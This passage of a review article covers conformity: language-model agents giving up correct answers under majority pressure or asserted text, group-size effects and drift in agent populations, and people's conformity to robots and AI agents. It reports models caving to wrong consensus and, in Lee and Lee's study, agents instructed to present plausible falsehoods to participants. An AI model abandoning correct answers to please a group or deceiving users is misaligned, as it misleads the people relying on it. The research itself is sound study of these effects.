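A dissenter helped Asch's participants a great deal but helps models less reliably. When one participant from the other group gave the correct answer, the models Soffer and colleagues tested followed their own group's wrong answer more often, at a rate of 21.4 percent. The larger Qwen2 model in BenchForm also did worse when one of the six agents disagreed with the others, although Llama 3 70B did better as the majority shrank.

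In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, reasoning step by step before answering cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent and removed most of the differences between groups. In Kohli's panel, the same technique raised the correlation between errors from 0.39 to 0.46. Many current models reason before they answer, so their agreement may come more from common origins than from following one another.

### Pressure without a speaker

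A model that changes its answer after six agents contradict it may be responding to the agents or only to six lines of text that contain an answer. BenchForm cannot distinguish the two. Hu and Qu (2026) separated them in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* by removing the agents and keeping the text.

Hu and Qu tested six small open models on seven sets of questions. They had a model answer a question and noted which wrong option it had considered most likely. They then inserted six lines asserting that option and asked the question again, varying only the supposed source of the asserted answer.

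| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer asserted | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer in the words of named people | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

With no speaker, the change above the double-checking rate was still about four fifths of what the expert panel produced. Numbered persons produced less change than no speaker. In a smaller test with two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 92 percent of correct answers, while six named speakers overturned 63 percent.

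The models abandoned only 15 percent of their correct answers when the lines asserted an option that was not on the list. The effect was also weaker when the lines were labeled as an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat an asserted answer as evidence, which is closer to informational than to normative influence.

To measure peer pressure, researchers therefore have to subtract the effect of the same words on their own from BenchForm's 24 percent conformity rate, as they would with a single-agent control. The result also suggests that agents sharing a chat could converge merely because the first answer remains there for all of them to read. To get opinions worth counting separately, a designer has to collect each agent's answer before showing it the others' answers.

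The models Hu and Qu tested were far smaller than those behind popular assistants, and they answered without reasoning first. Larger models were more independent in BenchForm, but in the one model family that Hu and Qu tested at several sizes, the larger ones conformed more often, so the effect of size is unclear.

### How group size changes the choice

Agents can also settle on something that none of them preferred at the start. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, August 2026) examines what populations of agents choose in the naming game. Two agents drawn at random each pick one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they do not. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings, and all the agents in a population run on the same model. The study was led from City St George's, University of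 London, and Quadir, who wrote the university's account of it, notes that nobody tells the agents they are in a group.

A single agent running on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay". With the same model, words and rules, populations of six or more leaned towards "gay", so group size alone reversed the choice. Agents running on four different models had almost identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet two of the populations settled on "her" and two on "his".

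In a small population, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome, and these tend to be on the word the agents initially prefer. Luck evens out in a large population, so the result depends on how the model reacts to its memory of past matches, which can favour a different word. In a preprint by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", and the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 to 100 percent as the population grew. The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

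Flint and colleagues simulated large populations from recorded probabilities instead of running thousands of live models, and earning points by matching words is very different from advising someone. Still, a developer who has tested one agent, or three, cannot assume that six will reach the same position. The majority's influence also seems to persist in large groups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that it stayed stable or grew slightly stronger as populations increased from 20 to 500 agents.

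### Agents that drift from their position

Agents instructed to take the same position may not hold it for long. Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello simulated echo chambers, in which all the agents started with the same view on a divisive topic and then discussed it. Even with nobody to contradict them, the agents moved away from their starting view, often towards liberal positions, according to Aiello's research group, NERDS (2026). The preprint, *Unmasking Conversational Bias* (2025), describes chambers of two agents and reports especially large shifts where both began as conservatives.

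The likely reason is that an instruction competes with the model's own leaning, which all the agents share. *SPASM* (2026) adds a hypothesis about conversations between agents. A model trained as a helpful assistant may gradually slip back into that role, its partner then matches that tone, and each reply reinforces the last.

An agent that holds to its position can counteract another agent's influence on a group. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed agents in networks of 18 to 42 and gave one of them a fixed position to promote on a policy. The others generally moved from the model's usual opinion towards the promoter's. When a second promoter argued the opposite, they ended much closer to the model's usual opinion.

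Agents that drift from their assigned positions can still agree with each other, because they share the same leaning and so drift in the same direction. A person who talks with three agents instructed to defend a conservative policy may end up hearing three moderate ones. An experimenter who records only the instructions would then attribute to the group a position it no longer held.

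## Whether people conform to groups of machines

Language models often give up a correct answer when several other agents contradict them. Well before such models existed, researchers began testing whether people would do the same, using robots in place of the human accomplices in Asch's conformity experiments. Adults mostly ignored the robots when they were obviously wrong, but some followed them on questions without a clear answer. Newer experiments use avatars, synthetic voices and language models, but few confront one person with several AI agents.

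### Robots in Asch's experiment

In *A peer pressure experiment* (2014), Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues recreated Asch's experiment with robots. Participants conformed to groups of people but not to groups of robots, whether the task was clear or ambiguous.

Two years later, the same team gave a fuller account of this kind of experiment in *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016). Each participant sat last in a row, after four human accomplices or four Nao robots. Each robot had its own outfit and the recorded voice of one of the accomplices, so that participants would see the robots as individuals. People misjudged the clear lines 2 percent of the time when working alone and 1 percent of the time with robots that always chose the wrong line.

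Participants also gave the past tense of English verbs. The accomplices and robots added "-ed" to every verb, even when this produced errors such as "runned". Each participant had a different verb from the others in that round, so someone who conformed often had to apply the pattern to a new word.

| Share of verbs given an "-ed" ending | Alone | After four robots | After four people |
|---|---|---|---|
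| Verbs with only an irregular past tense, such as "run" | 6% | 11% | 27% |
| Verbs with two accepted forms, such as "dive" | 39% | 43% | 59% |

The small increases with robots could be due to chance. But only 19 people faced the robots, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used Asch's original line lengths with 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, twenty sat with three human accomplices, and twenty sat with three Nao robots. The robots had different names, voices and eye colours, and they sometimes looked at the participant after answering. The experimenter made eye contact with them as if they were people.

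The human accomplices made participants less accurate, and 83 percent of the participants' wrong answers matched the group's. The robots had no measurable effect. A badly designed task cannot explain this, because participants conformed to people with the same lines and procedure.

Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a school in Plymouth, England. Those who sat with the robots made more mistakes than those who worked alone, but only in rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74 percent of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Guessing would have produced a match in about half of the wrong answers, because each round had two wrong lines to choose from.

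The experiment did not test children with human accomplices, because it is hard to get children to act convincingly. It therefore can't show whether robots influence a child as much as classmates do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. Paul Harris, a Harvard psychologist, told Bruce Bower of Science News that a robot's glances at a child might have mattered too. Still, *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (2026) reports the same split in the wider literature: children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults resist in many studies.

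### Questions without an obvious answer

Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, suspected that earlier robots had failed to sway people because their answers were plainly wrong. The researchers replaced the lines with a game in which a player hears a word, such as "irony", and picks the best match from six cards with whimsical drawings. Each participant played with three robots, small snowman-shaped toys with different clothes and voices. After everyone had picked a card, a screen showed how many players had chosen each one, and the participant could switch before learning the right answer. In six of the twenty rounds, all three robots picked a plausible card that the participant had not chosen.

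The 15 people who saw the robots' first choices switched in 29 percent of these rounds, while another 15 who did not see them switched in 6 percent. Salomons and colleagues compare the 29 percent with Asch's 37 percent, but changing a guess about a drawing is much easier than denying what one can see. In the one test round where a drawing clearly fitted the word, nobody switched.

The robots' choice was correct in half of the test rounds. Participants who followed the robots and were right followed them again in the next test round 55 percent of the time. Those who were misled followed them again 29 percent of the time, and more than half of them never followed the robots again. These percentages are rough because the 15 participants switched only about 26 times in total.

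When asked why they had switched, 69 percent of those who saw the robots' choices said that the robots were cleverer or that a majority is more likely to be right. Nobody named peer pressure. Yet people who saw the robots' choices reported feeling more pressure than those who did not, and those who felt more pressure switched more often. One participant felt manipulated and deliberately went against the robots, which looks like reactance. *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, by Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 63 people and concludes that robots cause both informational and normative conformity.

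Brandstetter's team did not get people to conform to four robots, even on a hard task. *Do the Number of Robots and the Participant's Gender Influence Conformity Effect* (Shiomi and Hagita, 2019) tested whether more robots would increase conformity. In the study, 54 adults heard answers from two, four or six small robots, then compared lines that differed by only one to three millimetres. People conformed more to six robots than to two or four, with no reliable difference between two and four. Asch found that conformity to people grew little once the group was larger than three, so machines may need larger groups to have an effect. But nobody in the robot study judged the lines alone, so it is unclear how many errors came from the difficulty of the task. People who sat with six robots did not report being influenced more than those who sat with two.

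### The same advice from a person or an AI

A robot differs from a person in many ways besides being a machine. Virtual reality lets researchers keep the appearance constant and change only whether participants believe a person or a machine is in control.

In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) asked 103 people to judge privately whether characters in short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. Two weeks later, each participant judged the same characters again after three accomplices had contradicted the participant's first judgments. On average, participants changed 43 percent of their judgments. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the accomplices, since the stories were deliberately ambivalent.

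In a second experiment, 138 people faced a group of avatars in virtual reality, supposedly controlled by either humans or AI. The participants changed their judgments 28 percent of the time, regardless of which they believed. Bocian and colleagues describe an earlier virtual version of Asch's line experiment with the same result. A humanlike body may produce social pressure even when people think a program controls it.

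*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) studied conformity without physical robots. Sixty people played an assistant physician who had to choose between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses, each from a human or an AI clinician. The symptom and each earlier diagnosis were each right two thirds of the time, so a diagnosis supported by the symptom and two clinicians was 89 percent likely to be correct.

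Participants gave AI and human diagnoses about the same weight as evidence, but gave human diagnoses some extra weight beyond that. Zhong and colleagues call this extra weight normative influence, though it could reflect greater trust in people rather than a desire for their approval. In a second experiment, where the advisers' accuracy varied, the preference for humans disappeared. The instructions also said that every clinician had independent information, which would be misleading if said of three agents running on one model.

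### Six people and one artificial voice

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared how a human majority and AI influence people's answers to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Researchers at the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, a Russian bank, divided 165 people into four groups. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six accomplices, who all gave the same answers. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, those answers went against the usual moral view.

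The other two groups heard a single artificial voice, so this was not a test of conformity to a group of machines. Participants believed the voice came from an autonomous AI system, but a hidden assistant was playing recordings. One group heard only an answer, while the other also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

Venerina and colleagues report that the voice that gave reasons produced about as much conformity as the six human accomplices, while the voice that gave none produced clearly less. Their description of the measure is confusing. They calculated how far each participant's answers were from "predicted" answers derived from the control group, and counted a smaller distance as more conformity. But the accomplices and the voice were supposed to contradict the control group, so a smaller distance should mean less conformity. The ranking makes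 sense only if "predicted" refers to the scripted answers.

The comparison between spoken and written answers does not depend on that measure. Participants gave their answers aloud and also wrote them on an individual form. In the group with human accomplices, the two differed 56 percent of the time, which suggests a great deal of compliance. With the artificial voice, they differed 2.6 percent of the time when it gave reasons and 0.8 percent when it did not. One participant who had heard only answers without reasons said, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me."

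Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's moral views, possibly lastingly, but matching answers in a single session do not establish a lasting change. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the number of voices from the effect of reasons, because the AI gave reasons and the six people did not. Separating the two would take a condition with six artificial voices and another with one person.

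### Groups of people and language models

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used real language-model agents and varied their share of the group. In each session, 24 players met in random pairs for 40 rounds. Both players in a pair saw the same abstract shape made of geometric pieces, and each described it in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and earned more money the more similar the sentences were. The human players knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

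The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that handles images and text. Only their shared training coordinated them. They were not told to promote a particular description, but their first descriptions were already much more alike than the human players'.

| Share of agents | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
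| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

A few agents adapted to the human players and seemed to help the group agree. With more agents, the group was split between two approaches and agreed less. When agents made up 75 percent of the group, agreement returned, but with people adapting to the agents. People and agents had settled on descriptions involving a sitting rabbit in the group with few agents, but they listed triangles and squares in the group with the most.

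In a questionnaire afterwards, players in groups with up to 50 percent agents said they were less willing to adopt a description they thought came from an AI. At 75 percent this reluctance reversed, but these players were also less satisfied with the final description than those in the group with few agents. Chen and colleagues interpret this as players conforming without real endorsement.

However, only six people were in the group with the most agents. The experiment had 127 human participants, but 48 of them were in three other sessions that tested different kinds of agents. Judging by these numbers, each condition had only one session. Players in a session influence one another, so one person's early idea can spread through the whole group, and a second session with the same share of agents might have ended differently.

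The payments also encouraged people to adopt the agents' language. With 18 agents among 24 players, a person's next partner was an agent about 78 percent of the time, so describing triangles was the best way to earn money, whatever the person thought of the description.

### What makes people follow machines

Adults tend to follow machines more readily when they are unsure of the answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes the same contrast between simple perceptual tasks and uncertain ones, such as judging emotions. But four robots did not influence Beckner's participants even on ambiguous lines and verbs.

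Trust probably explains part of the difference. In a line experiment, people can see that the robots are wrong, so each wrong answer gives them more reason to ignore the robots' next answer. Human accomplices lose credibility in the same way, but people may still follow them to avoid standing out. Adults seem to feel much less pressure to fit in with robots. Children may feel more of this pressure than adults, or may trust robots more, and we can't tell which from Vollmer's experiment.

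It is less clear whether machines have more influence when people see them as separate individuals. Beckner's and Vollmer's teams made their robots distinct, but adults still ignored them. Shiomi and Hagita's robots were identical apart from slightly different voices, yet six of them had more influence than two. None of these experiments compared distinct robots with identical ones on the same task, which would test this directly.

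The robots also said very little. They named a line, conjugated a verb or picked a card, and Salomons and colleagues kept them silent during the test rounds so that they could not persuade anyone. They could not explain their answers or reply to objections. Language-model agents can do both, and many people already ask them for advice, whereas an adult in 2018 had little reason to think that a toy robot shaped like a snowman knew better. On the other hand, agents in a text chat have no body and cannot stare at anyone.

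The robot experiments also lacked a single-agent control. Salomons's players might have switched just as often if they had played with only one robot and it had picked a different card.

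## One agent compared with three or five in a discussion

Song and colleagues at the National University of Singapore asked people to discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents, which gave their experiment the single-agent control that the robot studies lacked. Three disagreeing agents changed people's opinions more than one did, but five had no clear advantage over three. The researchers think five agents provoked reactance, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

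### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 104 adults online, paid them $5.50 each for a session of about 45 minutes, and analysed the answers of 94. Of these, 31 talked with one agent, 33 with three and 30 with five. The topics were whether self-driving cars should be allowed on public roads and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The researchers chose issues they considered fairly neutral but familiar enough for anyone to discuss.

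Participants knew the agents were AI. The agents had human first names, such as Bella and Cody, and cartoon portraits in different colours. A separate host agent introduced each topic and invited the others to speak, so even people in the one-agent group heard from two agents, only one of which took a side. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

The researchers wrote five arguments for each side of each topic. A participant who supported self-driving cars might read that the cars' sensors sometimes fail, that the cars collect data about passengers, and that nobody knows whom to blame after an accident. Groups of three or five agents took turns presenting the arguments, while an agent working alone presented them all in the same order.

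The experiment used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 only to write replies of about 20 words to what the participant had typed, so the model's age matters less than in most experiments of this kind. A current model that wrote its own arguments might well be more persuasive, but that would help both one agent and five.

Before and after the conversations, participants answered five questions about each topic on a scale from 1 to 6 with no neutral option. Opinion change is the movement towards the agents' side. If a supporter of self-driving cars goes from 5 to 4 after talking with agents who oppose them, the change is +1, and if she goes from 5 to 5.5, it is −0.5.

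### Opinions when the agents disagreed

People who faced three disagreeing agents moved 0.51 points towards them on average. People who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it, which is little enough to be due to chance. The amplification is therefore

0.51 − (−0.16) = 0.67 points

The same arguments apparently had no effect when they came from one agent but some effect when three agents shared them. The groups were small, though, and the true difference could easily be as little as 0.2 points or as much as 1.1. Harkins and Petty found a similar advantage for several human speakers in 1981.

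The result for five agents is less clear. The paper shows their average only on a chart, and the one reliable difference it reports is between three agents and one. According to NUS Computing's *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), an article from the researchers' own university, influence dropped when five agents disagreed with the participant. But when participants described in their own words how the disagreeing agents had influenced them, 18 percent mentioned some change of opinion with one agent, 29 percent with three, and 37 percent with five.

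The number of agents also mattered on only one of the two topics. On video games, people moved 0.33 points towards three agents and 0.22 points away from one, counting conversations in which the agents agreed with them and conversations in which the agents disagreed. On self-driving cars, the groups hardly differed. NUS Computing does not mention this serious weakness. A general tendency to follow a larger group should appear on both topics. Familiarity with the topics does not obviously explain the difference, because most participants drove often and at least 74 percent of each group had played violent video games.

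Another problem is that Song and colleagues made four comparisons of the groups' opinion change: one on each of the two topics, one with agreeing agents, and one with disagreeing agents. The more comparisons there are, the more likely one of them is to look impressive by luck. If the number of agents had no effect, a difference as large as the one with disagreeing agents would still occur about 3 percent of the time, and one as large as the difference on video games about 2 percent. A strict correction for four comparisons would require a probability below 1.25 percent, so neither result would pass.

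### Opinions when the agents agreed

When the agents shared the participant's view, the researchers measured polarization, meaning how far the participant's opinion was from the middle of the scale (3.5). Polarization rose by 0.58 points with five agents, 0.13 with three and 0.25 with one.

Five agents polarized people more than three did, but the difference between five agents and one was not reliable, and three agents had the smallest effect. If each additional agreeing voice made people more certain, one would expect three agents to have a larger effect than one. The results therefore support a weaker claim than NUS Computing's conclusion that more agents led to stronger polarization, which it compares to an echo chamber.

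The increase also may not have come from people who grew keener on a view they shared with the agents. If it had, people in the five-agent group should also have moved further towards the agents, because polarization and movement towards the agents are equal for anyone who starts on the agents' side and stays there. But the groups did not differ reliably in movement towards agreeing agents. The measures differ only when someone is on the opposite side of the midpoint from the agents. For example, a person who goes from 4 to 2 moves two points away from agents that support the proposal, but becomes one point more polarized. Some of the polarization may therefore have come from people who turned against agents that agreed with them.

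### Pressure to agree

After the conversations, participants also rated statements about the agents' influence on a scale from 1 to 7. Two statements measured informational influence, such as whether the agents had persuaded the participant to accept their opinion. Two others measured normative influence: whether the participant felt obliged to agree, and whether they accepted the agents' opinion without being persuaded by it, which is close to the definition of compliance.

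Normative influence differed reliably between the groups in all four comparisons, but informational influence did not in any of them. On self-driving cars, normative influence averaged 3.13 with one agent and 3.83 with five, and on video games it averaged 2.92 and 3.72. This is the experiment's best-supported result because it appears on both topics, and it is almost the reverse of what Deutsch and Gerard expected of a machine.

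Even with five agents, the average was below 4, the middle of the scale. The difference also appeared when the agents agreed with the participant, who then had no opposing view to give in to, so the ratings may partly reflect a more general impression that the larger group was insistent.

The printed averages contain an error. The paper gives identical figures for agreeing and disagreeing agents, 2.935 with one agent and 3.750 with five. But each participant had one conversation of each kind and one on each topic, so the averages for agreeing and disagreeing agents should have the same sum as the averages for the two topics. With one agent, they add up to 5.87 instead of 6.05. If the printed figures are correct for one kind of conversation, those for the other should be about 3.11 with one agent and 3.80 with five. The conclusion still holds, because the averages are well above those for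 one agent when there are five, whichever figures are correct.

Some participants said they felt excluded or pressured by the agents. One person in the three-agent group recalled a message to the effect that Bella, Cody and Nathan all agreed, which "for a split second made me feel like an outsider." Another felt like the odd one out. In the five-agent group, one participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of", and others felt cornered or ganged up on. Remarks about exclusion came almost entirely from conversations in which the agents disagreed with the participant.

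Most people did not feel pressured. NUS Computing reports that 3 percent of participants said they felt pressure with one agent, 12 percent with three and 20 percent with five. In groups of about 30, that is one, four and six people.

The host may have caused some of the pressure. According to the participant who felt like the odd one out, the host made a point of saying that the other agents agreed with each other. The agents also praised each other's arguments, with lines such as "I couldn't agree with Cody more". The experiment kept the arguments the same, but only people who talked with several agents read these endorsements and announcements of agreement. To find out how much they added to the pressure, researchers could rerun the three-agent condition with a silent host and agents that never mention each other.

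Age could explain another part of the difference. The five-agent group averaged 32 years old, while the other two averaged 38 and 39. Among people who talked with five agents about self-driving cars, each year of age was associated with about 0.035 points less felt normative influence. By that estimate, the age gap accounts for about 0.23 of the 0.70 points between one agent and five on that topic. Age would leave most of the difference unexplained, but the estimate comes from only 30 people.

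Normative influence rose with the number of agents. The study found no such rise in informational influence, but with 30 people per group it could easily have missed a modest one, so the results don't establish that people changed their opinions because of social pressure. Participants gave their final opinions in a survey after the chat, when they no longer had to face the agents. Someone who had agreed only to end an awkward conversation could have gone back to their original answer. The change therefore looks like more than compliance, but nobody questioned the participants again days or weeks later, so it would be premature to call it conversion.

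### The reactance explanation

According to reactance theory, people resist persuasion to restore a freedom they feel is under threat. They can restore it directly by doing what the message discourages, like a teenager who lights another cigarette after a lecture on smoking. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* notes that people may also think less of whoever threatened their freedom. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) adds that an open attempt to persuade is likely to provoke reactance, especially on issues people consider personally important.

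Song and colleagues use this theory to explain why five agents did not change opinions more than three did. They suggest that five agents all arguing against one person made the discussion so one-sided that some participants felt threatened and held on to their opinions more firmly. Some participants' remarks fit this account well. One called the agents "extremely pushy", and another said that they "all had an agenda". The researchers also report that 12 people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position, compared with 7 in the three-agent group. They say that the 12 were 30 percent of the group, but 12 of 30 is 40 percent, so either the count or the percentage is wrong. Even if 12 is right, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

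Other results from the same experiment fit the pressure explanation less well. People felt no more pressure with five disagreeing agents than with three, although they should have if pressure caused the resistance. Felt normative influence averaged 3.85 with three agents and either 3.75 or about 3.80 with five, depending on which of the printed averages is wrong.

The groups showed no reliable difference in polarization when the agents disagreed, although people who harden their views when contradicted should also become more polarized. Participants rated the five disagreeing agents 5.30 out of 7 for likeability, compared with 5.12 for three, and found the five slightly more balanced. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they do not suggest that the five agents annoyed people. People who talked with a single disagreeing agent also moved slightly away from its position on average,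 even though they faced no group.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require participants to have been angry, is that the effect of extra voices levels off after three, as it did in Asch's experiments. Participants may also have stopped treating the agents as separate sources once they noticed how neatly the agents agreed. One participant said that they "seemed like a bandwagon". However, levelling off would not explain a drop in influence from three agents to five. If larger studies confirm that drop, reactance or something like it becomes more likely.

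Researchers now ask people about reactance, though they once thought they could only infer it from its effects. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, the questionnaire included statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me." Participants also reported whether the message had made them angry and whether their thoughts while watching had been mostly unfavourable.

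Song and colleagues did not ask such questions, but they recommend that future studies do. *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* explains that behaviour alone does not show why a person didn't follow a robot's cue, because they may be angry or may not have understood it. Similarly, someone who keeps their opinion after talking with five agents may just have found the arguments weak.

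Machines can provoke reactance. *Don't touch that dial* studied a smart thermostat that changed its own settings. Participants reported more anger and more negative thoughts when the reason for the change was not transparent. But persuasion by a machine does not always provoke reactance. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026), four-legged virtual characters tried to influence people in tasks involving rubbish, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance ranged from 1.81 to 2.88 on a 7-point scale, whatever the characters did.

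If Song and colleagues are right, people who face five disagreeing agents should report more anger and a greater threat to their freedom than people who face three. The angriest people should be the most likely to shift their opinions away from the agents' position. If everyone stays calm and five agents are still no more persuasive than three, levelling off is the better explanation.

### Opinions about paintings

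The same team also tested agents on a matter of taste. In *The More, the Stronger?*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked people to discuss two paintings with either one or five AI agents. This time, five agents changed opinions significantly more than one did, and participants moved closer to the view the agents expressed.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. The painting study had no three-agent condition, so it cannot show whether five agents are more persuasive than three. In the discussion of social issues, five agents had no reliable advantage over one, but a moderate effect could easily go undetected in a group of 30 people. Both results are consistent with influence rising between one agent and three and then staying flat.

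The subject may also matter, because reactance may be stronger on issues that people care about. Someone who thinks violent games should be regulated has probably heard the opposing arguments before and may have defended that view in front of friends, while few people have a position to defend on a painting they have just seen. If this explanation is right, five agents praising a painting together are less likely to provoke reactance than five agents arguing against someone's view on violent games.

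Comments on a painting can also change what a person sees. One agent might mention the light in a window and another an odd expression on a face, and the viewer can check each remark by looking. Five agents that point out different details may seem more like five observers than a crowd demanding agreement. If so, their influence would be largely informational. Measuring informational and normative influence in both kinds of discussion would test this.

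Song and colleagues name three other things that may strengthen or weaken the influence of several agents on opinions about paintings: what participants already believed, whether the agents' comments seemed inauthentic, and how closely the agents' preferences matched the participants' own. Authenticity is a particular problem for AI agents. If an agent says a painting moved it to tears, most people will doubt it, and hearing the same claim from five agents may make it less believable. Arguments about a topic like road safety avoid this problem because they do not depend on the speaker's feelings.

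### Larger studies

Neither result appears to have been replicated in a large study yet. A useful next study would compare one, three and five agents on both a social issue and a painting, with many more people in each group and direct questions about reactance. Including two and four agents, as the team suggests, would also help because influence could peak anywhere between one and five.

In a larger 2026 experiment by Lee and Lee, all 127 participants talked with several agents. The conditions differed in whether the agents formed a majority against the participant, included a dissenter or gradually changed sides. Without a single-agent control, the experiment cannot measure amplification, but it can show whether it matters how the agents come to agree.

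## Agents that dissent or change sides

Most conformity experiments put one person in front of a united group. The social psychologist Serge Moscovici instead asked how a minority can persuade a majority. He thought a majority mostly gets outward agreement, while a minority that sticks to its view can change what people privately believe. If that holds for AI agents, one agent that keeps objecting might have a more lasting effect than three that all agree. Lee and Lee tested this with their 127 participants.

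### A consistent minority

*Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes Moscovici's best-known experiment, from 1969. Four participants and two accomplices judged the colour of slides that were all blue and differed only in brightness. When the accomplices called every slide green, participants said green 8.42 percent of the time. When the accomplices called two thirds of the slides green, participants said green 1.25 percent of the time. People who answered without accomplices said green 0.25 percent of the time.

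Each participant then took a colour test alone, naming the colour of disks between blue and green. People who had sat with the consistent minority called some disks green that others would call blue. Those who had never said green in front of the group were the most likely to do this. Moscovici took this result as a sign of conversion.

In a 1976 experiment, a majority of four accomplices got two participants to say green 40.16 percent of the time, while a minority of two accomplices got four participants to say it 10.07 percent of the time. But only the minority affected participants' answers on a private colour test afterwards.

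Moscovici explains this by what people pay attention to. Someone who disagrees with a majority wonders why he doesn't see what everyone else sees, and thinks more about their answers than about the slide. A minority's answer seems wrong at first, but if the minority persists, people look at the slide again to check. They avoid agreeing openly, since that would make them deviants too, but checking can change their minds.

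The minority in these experiments always had two members. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) explain in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task* that participants could have dismissed a single accomplice as eccentric or confused about the task. A user could similarly dismiss a single dissenting chatbot as a glitch.

### Doubts about conversion

Participants in the colour test who had heard "green" many times may have just picked up the word. Moscovici and Personnaz therefore measured afterimages, the colours people see on a white screen after staring at something coloured. Blue leaves a yellow-orange afterimage and green leaves a red-purple one. Few people know this, so a participant could not adjust her answer to match what she had heard.

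In the first of two experiments, 46 students saw a blue slide that an accomplice kept calling green. Some had read that 82 percent of earlier participants agreed with the accomplice, and others that only 18 percent did. Almost nobody said green, but the students' afterimages moved towards red-purple only when the accomplice represented a minority. In the second experiment, with 14 people per group, the average afterimage rating on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple rose from 5.10 to 6.59 with the minority and fell from 5.06 to 4.71 with the majority.

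This effect probably isn't real. Sorrentino, King and Leo failed to replicate it in *The influence of the minority on perception*. According to Butera and colleagues, that study found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment, perhaps because suspicious people stare more intently at the slide. Another team found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. *Majority and minority influence using the afterimage paradigm* (Martin, 1998) reports five more attempts. Afterimages drifted towards red-purple over a series of trials, and a shift appeared for both majority and minority sources only when there were more trials after the influence than before it.

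Moscovici and Personnaz had called the phenomenon more suggestive than firmly established, but they responded to the first replication by saying that "there are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality". This defence is weak because their theory's main support came from the laboratory.

The broader theory does not depend on afterimages, and evidence supports part of it. Butera and colleagues cite a 1994 meta-analysis by Wendy Wood's team, which found that minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones. The meta-analysis did not find that majorities win only outward agreement. In experiments by Diane Mackie in 1987, students who learned that most other students disagreed with them changed their private opinions, and the change lasted at least a week.

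The kind of question matters too. In a 1984 experiment similar to Asch's, Gabriel Mugny told some participants that the lines involved optical illusions. Their public and private answers then shifted toward the majority's but not toward the minority's. People who doubt their own eyes have good reason to trust the larger group. Trivia questions are similar, because one side must be mistaken, so Moscovici's pattern may be least likely on the questions where AI advice is easiest to test.

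### Three agents, three arrangements

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, give the full account of their experiment. The participants lived in Britain or the United States and were 49 years old on average. Each had two discussions in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents, under one of three arrangements:

- All three agents opposed the participant throughout (41 people).
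- One agent opposed the participant throughout, while the other two supported them (43 people).
- Opposition spread. One agent opposed the participant at first, a second changed sides in the third round and the last changed sides in the fourth (43 people).

One discussion was about a value question with no correct answer, such as whether customers must always tip at restaurants. The other was about a factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Half of these statements were true. Agents that had to oppose a true statement were instructed to present a plausible falsehood as fact.

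Participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100, before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. Lee and Lee calculated the change in opinion in two ways. Net movement counts change towards the opposing view as positive and change away from it as negative, while absolute movement ignores direction. If one person moves 20 points towards the opposing view and another moves 20 points away, the average net movement is 0 and the average absolute movement is 20.

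### How far opinions moved

The table shows the averages after the last round and the share of people who crossed from one side of the scale to the other at least once.

| Discussion and arrangement | Net movement towards the opposing view | Absolute movement | Changed sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, all oppose | 16.2 | 39.5 | 46% |
| Factual, one opposes | 13.7 | 28.5 | 26% |
| Factual, opposition spreads | 8.4 | 24.2 | 37% |
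| Value, all oppose | 5.2 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Value, one opposes | −2.2 | 15.4 | 9% |
| Value, opposition spreads | −2.1 | 15.5 | 9% |

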